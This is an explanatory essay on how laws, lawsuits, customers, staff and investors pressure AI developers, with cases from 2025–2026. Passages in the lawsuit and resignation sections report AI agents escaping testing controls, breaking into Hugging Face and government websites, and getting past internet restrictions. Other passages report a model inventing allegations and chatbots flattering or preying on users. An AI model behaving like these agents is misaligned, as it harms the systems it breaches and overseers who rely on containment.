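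None of the three is close to becoming law. In September the FRONTIER Act was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), and Cantwell could chair the committee that handles such bills. But Donald Trump could veto anything they pass. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and permanently ban superintelligent AI. Other proposals are narrower, such as a bipartisan bill that would require developers to keep a working way to shut their systems down, described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

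The weeks before a new Congress are a good time for outsiders to suggest wording, because the sponsors of expiring bills have to decide what to change before reintroducing them.

### Regulatory capture

Critics of nearly all these proposals warn of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of using fear to bring this about. Axios reported that he also made sure the June executive order did not create a licensing system, because he thought one would favour the biggest developers.

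This objection is usually about cost. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said of Amodei's plan that when only rich companies can afford to follow the rules, those companies get to write them and shut out everyone else. His other complaint, which the June order makes hard to dismiss, was that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

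The commentator amuse, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, is more worried about a shortage of assessors. If only a few firms are licensed to assess developers, a growing company could run out of money while waiting months for an appointment. Established developers could presumably book early and pay more. OpenAI's lobbyists back parts of the FRONTIER Act.

Supporters of the act reply that its duties depend on size. A company needs a licensed assessor only if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Start-ups fall far below these thresholds, which mostly answers the complaint about them, but a mid-sized developer approaching the thresholds might hold back its growth to stay below them. The bill also requires assessors to be independent of the AI industry and orders a yearly public report on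 whether there are enough of them.

Amodei's proposal also includes measures that a company trying to protect itself would leave out. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants developers that follow the federal rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. This position is less convenient for Anthropic than its June framework, which accepted that Congress could override state laws if the federal rules were at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

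OpenAI's proposal from the same period described how federal law should override state law in much more detail than how anyone would measure risk or approve assessors, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If Congress enacted the override first, developers would be free of the state laws before the federal system worked.

Trump's accusation was almost the opposite of Sacks's. In September he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules can't easily both ruin the leading developers and secure their dominance, so anyone alleging regulatory capture should say which rule helps which company, and how.

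The evidence that companies weaken rules is stronger than the evidence that they use strict rules against rivals. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After technology companies lobbied against the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. OpenAI had also lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves.

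A legislator can use a developer's expertise without giving the developer control over the law. Companies should have to submit their proposed wording in public, so that anyone can compare it with the final text. A levy on all large developers could pay for assessments, and the regulator could choose the assessor so that companies can't hire the most lenient one. Anthropic has itself suggested a system for assigning evaluators. If no licensed assessor is available within, say, 60 days, the regulator should have to provide one, so that a shortage can't keep a smaller competitor's model off the market.

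## Pressure from staff, customers, investors, courts and the press

Most people who object to a release have no legal power over it, but users can cancel subscriptions, journalists can embarrass executives, and employees can resign. How well this pressure works depends on what the developer stands to lose, how soon, and whether the people who feel the loss can change the product.

| Source of pressure | What the developer stands to lose | How soon | Who feels it first |
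|---|---|---|---|
| Users and business customers | Subscriptions and contracts | Days | Product and sales managers |
| Press and politicians | Reputation, and the goodwill of officials | Hours to weeks | Communications and policy staff |
| Courts | Damages, control over its own practices, secrets that come out as evidence | Usually years, though legal costs start at once | Lawyers, then the board |
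| Staff | Researchers who are hard to replace | Days if many threaten to leave together, otherwise months | Research managers and the chief executive |
| Investors | Its share price, new money, votes on directors | Minutes for the price, up to a year for a vote | The finance chief and the board |

### Users and the return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed the option to use older models, including GPT-4o. Many people were attached to GPT-4o's warm manner. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes by a user whom GPT-4o had helped through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that complaints filled Sam Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit and that some subscribers cancelled.

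By Sunday, three days after the launch, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. Within days it was again available by default to all paying users, and he promised plenty of notice before any future removal, according to VentureBeat.

The complaints almost certainly caused OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. The company had meant GPT-5 to replace it, and Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about what they liked in the older model, as Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports. Nobody has suggested another reason for the reversal. It was also easy to do, because OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for software developers and only had to put it back on ChatGPT's model menu.

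GPT-4o's return to ChatGPT lasted six months, until OpenAI removed it again in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day, so the second removal put far fewer subscriptions at risk than the first.

### Gemma and Grok

Politicians can get a quick response even when they represent few customers. On October 31, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee published a letter to Google's chief executive complaining that Gemma, one of Google's open-weight models, had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. Within hours, Google announced that it was pulling Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*).

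Google was vague about why it removed Gemma from the site, but the timing makes Blackburn's letter the most likely reason. The activist Robby Starbuck had sued Google over similar fabrications nine days earlier, and Gemma had stayed on the site. Unlike Starbuck, Blackburn could question Google's representatives at a Senate hearing, and she had just done so about his case.

The change was small. Google removed the easiest way to use Gemma but didn't show that the model had become more truthful. Google said it had never intended Gemma for consumers with factual questions, and developers could still use the model through its programming interface, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Anyone who had downloaded Gemma could also keep using it. Three weeks later, Blackburn wrote again to complain that the company had failed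 to respond meaningfully (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025)).

Elon Musk's xAI took longer to act on a much worse problem. Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X were using xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. The company first limited image editing to paying subscribers, which critics called "monetizing abuse". Musk dismissed British threats to ban the service as "any excuse for censorship" and posted an image of the prime minister in a bikini, according to Crowell & Moring.

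On January 14, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures for any user to show real people in revealing clothing, and that X would block the generation of such images wherever they were illegal, DW reports. By then Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had opened an investigation that could end in a fine of 10% of global revenue. California's attorney general had started another, and several countries had blocked Grok or begun their own inquiries, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

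With so many people pressing X at once, nobody can say which of them succeeded. Judging by the second limit, the law probably mattered more than embarrassment, since X blocked these images where it could face legal trouble, whereas a company worried only about its reputation would have blocked them everywhere.

The fix only partly worked. According to TechSpot, reporters at The Verge using free accounts in Britain could still produce sexualised edits of women, often just by rewording the request. Ofcom had welcomed the announcement but kept its investigation open. Three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores. The stores were a good target because removal would hurt X far sooner than a fine would.

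### Lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Character.AI lets people create and talk to artificial characters. Starting in late 2024, several families sued the company, blaming its chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides. On October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations by November 25 and limit how long they could chat until then, according to Bloomberg's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025).

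No court had ordered Character.AI to ban teens from its chatbots. The lawsuits were probably a large part of the reason, but Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, also points to pressure from regulators. The day before the company announced the ban, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Some of the parents who had sued were also campaigning for the bill, so the two kinds of pressure are hard to separate. The company also had relatively few users to lose, because fewer than a tenth had said they were under 18.

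A ban on minors works only if the company can tell who is a minor. Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the ban, while others questioned how the company would check ages. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle with several families. The agreement spared the families a trial, but no court ruled on whether a developer is liable for what a chatbot tells a child.

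On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI in a lawsuit of creating a public nuisance, which means unreasonably interfering with something the public shares, such as its safety. He also accused the company of unfair competition, alleging that it misled people about its precautions. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", given the testing environment OpenAI had chosen (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

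OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major developer had identified. Anthropic and Meta have found that their own systems broke into places they shouldn't have. Those findings may persuade people that the problem is widespread, but they don't address the accusation that OpenAI failed to watch its agents.

It is too early to credit the suit with any change in how OpenAI builds or releases models. Bonta opened his investigation in September, and by the end of that month OpenAI had already introduced a new monitoring system, tightened its testing rules and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Later changes will be easier to attribute to the suit if they match something Bonta has asked for.

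NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that during the investigation, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, more than it had disclosed or outside researchers had found. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports Bonta's complaint that the company otherwise answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case survives OpenAI's first attempts to have it dismissed, the company will have to hand over internal documents. These could show what its managers knew before particular tests and launches, which outsiders can seldom establish.

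A final judgment could take many years. Californian cities and counties brought a nuisance case against makers of lead paint in 2000 and settled it in 2019. The state also has an interest in OpenAI's success. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the boom helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A settlement with supervised changes therefore seems more likely than an order that shuts down OpenAI's research.

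### Letters and resignations

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They feared that AI systems able to do AI research would speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, which people could support without wanting a slowdown now.

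The petition was unusual for a staff protest because its signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Both had enough authority to slow their own companies without a petition, but the signatories argued that any company that slowed down alone would lose too much to its competitors.

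The companies took no immediate action. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, Google said it was committed to developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment. Altman said on a podcast the same day that the industry might have to pace development (Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). OpenAI did pause training on its most capable models in September, but after an agent had got through a gap in its internet restrictions, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's 14-day wait before new models can help with its research is closer to what the signatories wanted, but its chief executive had signed the letter and may well have favoured such a wait already.

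The government did less. The accord the White House arranged in September covers monitoring and audits but has no mechanism for slowing developers down. A week earlier, Donald Trump had rejected global control of AI at the UN, which leaves little chance of the international effort the signatories had requested.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 125 million views. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* explains that he left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested, so he couldn't profit from what he said. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who stayed, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Hindustan Times' *Who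 are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger*).

Four days later, Amodei promised to admit embedded assessors. Coxon's post had drawn attention to the subject, and it may have affected when Amodei announced the plan or how much he promised. But Anthropic is unlikely to have devised the plan in four days, and it was also dealing with the aftermath of the summer's incidents.

Coxon also didn't identify a specific decision for Anthropic to correct or for regulators and journalists to investigate. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he worried about what it would do under more pressure.

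David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI about a month later, objected in an essay for The Atlantic to *iterative deployment*, the practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this guarantees some failures, and that they get more serious as models improve (NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*). He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that models behave well when nobody is looking, before anyone builds much more capable systems.

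OpenAI answered that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Altman had already promised to work with more outside evaluators in September, so that promise can't be credited to Robinson. OpenAI did not accept his condition on building the next systems. It said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to, which was true that autumn but leaves the decision with the company.

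Employees have far more power when they threaten to leave together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. They were defending him and a planned share sale that would have made many of them rich. No comparable group has threatened to leave unless a company delays a model.

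Someone who resigns alone can still help outsiders by naming a test the company skipped or a document a regulator should request. In California, staff who work on catastrophic risks can also report a serious danger to the attorney general without resigning, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation if they do.

### What Anthropic's shareholders can demand

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave the buyers very little say over its models. Each ordinary share carries one vote, but together they carry only 49.9% of the votes on general matters. A company that the seven founders control holds a single share with the other 50.1% (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can decide.

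Suppose shareholders propose that Anthropic delay every new model until an outside evaluator has finished testing it. If four founders object, the proposal can get at most 49.9% of the vote, even if every other shareholder supports it. The actual maximum is lower because the founders also owned about 1.7 billion ordinary shares together before the offering.

Shareholders can't replace the board either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The seventh director would give the trust a majority. The trust nominates that director, but a committee that the founders are expected to control has to agree, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains.

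Shareholders do have some weaker rights:

- They can put questions to management and use a proposal that is bound to lose to get an issue into the news.
- They can read the financial reports and risk disclosures that a listed company has to publish, and sue if these misled them.
- Under Delaware law, holders of at least $2 million in shares can sue the directors of a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. Such a suit is hard to win, because the law protects nearly any informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it.
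- They can sell. Directors may ignore a falling share price for a while, but employees who are paid partly in shares will notice it.

This arrangement lets the founders stay cautious even when investors want faster launches. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO*, so people who buy its shares have little reason to be surprised if it holds back a lucrative model. But if the founders become too eager to launch, investors who want more care will also have no way to outvote them.

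For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised child safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve child safety concerns (Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). Investors with safety concerns may have more influence through other routes. Amazon, which owns a large stake in Anthropic, affected the release of Fable 5 by reporting a flaw to officials.

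### The Pentagon and Claude's limits

Customers can also press a developer to remove safeguards. The Pentagon started using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September it asked to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This is Anthropic's own account, from a court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

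The Pentagon wouldn't accept those two limits. In early March 2026 it formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label more often associated with foreign adversaries. Military contractors must now certify that they don't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though other agencies may still use it, Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

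Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as a violation of the company's right to free speech. She found that officials had wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government, and that they had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

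On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing things the military considered necessary and permitted by contract. The judges held that a company can be a supply-chain risk under this law without a bad motive, and they didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" or disagree with Lin's conclusions (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). They also rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for its views, according to The Vanguard USA. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly isn't the kind of risk the law was written for.

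The majority has a point that an army can't depend on a tool that might refuse an order during an operation, but Henderson's distinction between a hidden danger and an open condition is more convincing, because the Pentagon knew about the limits and could have bought from someone else, as it did when it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic also argues that the majority's reading would apply to nearly every government contractor, since most control how their products work. The company asked for a rehearing in October.

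Anthropic says it removed most of the restrictions in response to the Pentagon's demands, before the designation. The designation did not make it remove the last two. It may still influence other developers, who have seen how much a refusal can cost while the courts decide. In the spring, the appeals court declined to suspend the designation during the case because it regarded the harm to Anthropic as mainly financial.

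GPT-4o's return was a milder case of pressure against caution. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model because it flattered people too much. A few months later, users who missed GPT-4o's warmth wanted it back, and OpenAI restored it within days. At least eight states have since sued OpenAI over chatbots that, they claim, feign compassion while preying on vulnerable people. Those lawsuits may take years to reach a judgment, so a product manager has good reason to satisfy users first.

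### Why hidden harms take longer to fix

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot each week. One fault annoys 1% of them, or a million people. Another makes the chatbot give dangerous medical advice to one user in ten million, or ten people. If one in every thousand people affected complains publicly, the developer will get 1,000 complaints a week about the first fault and about one every two years about the second. The second could easily do more harm in total, but managers would be unlikely to learn of it from complaints.

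The real difference is often larger, because the million annoyed users all know which product to blame, while people harmed by rare faults may not know what caused the harm. For example, the Australian government and the United Nations discovered only after the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI's agents had got into their websites too.

A rare fault can still be visible. Blackburn needed only one false answer from Gemma, since anyone could see from the text that it was false and she had enough influence to make Google read it. Grok's edits spread on the same network where people had requested them. Outsiders who know of a rare harm can try to make it visible by collecting cases until a pattern appears, as the families who sued Character.AI did, or by finding a prompt that reliably reproduces it. When the evidence exists only inside the company, outsiders need a subpoena or an evaluator's access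 to get it.

Fast corrections tend to remove the visible part of a problem. Google took Gemma off a website, and X blocked the requests that had made the news. Both companies could announce a response within days, while retraining and retesting a model usually takes much longer.

### Telling a lasting change from a brief retreat

The simplest check is to repeat the original test. A campaigner who got a bad result should save the exact prompt, the date and the type of account, then try again on the day of the announcement, a month later and whenever a new model comes out. Each round should also include reworded requests and cover the app, the website and the API. Grok would have failed this check on the first day, while Gemma would have passed on AI Studio but failed everywhere else.

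A change is also more likely to last if it is difficult to reverse. OpenAI could remove GPT-4o again because it had promised only to give notice. If its subscription terms had guaranteed access for a minimum period, users could have enforced that guarantee. A court-supervised settlement lasts even longer because the company needs a judge's approval to change it.

A change made under outside pressure is more likely to be reversed if it costs the developer money every month. Keeping an old model available takes computing power, and age checks turn away some adults along with the children. Managers will review these costs at the next budget, when fewer journalists are watching. They are much less likely to remove a better filter that hardly anyone notices.

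Finally, outsiders should check whether the developer changed the procedure that led to the mistake. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users complained, it corrected one launch. The complaints would also affect later decisions if OpenAI began asking users how attached they are to a model before retiring it. A company that has changed its procedure can usually say who must now approve a launch or which test it has added. If it can only point to the feature it withdrew, the same problem will probably return in another product.
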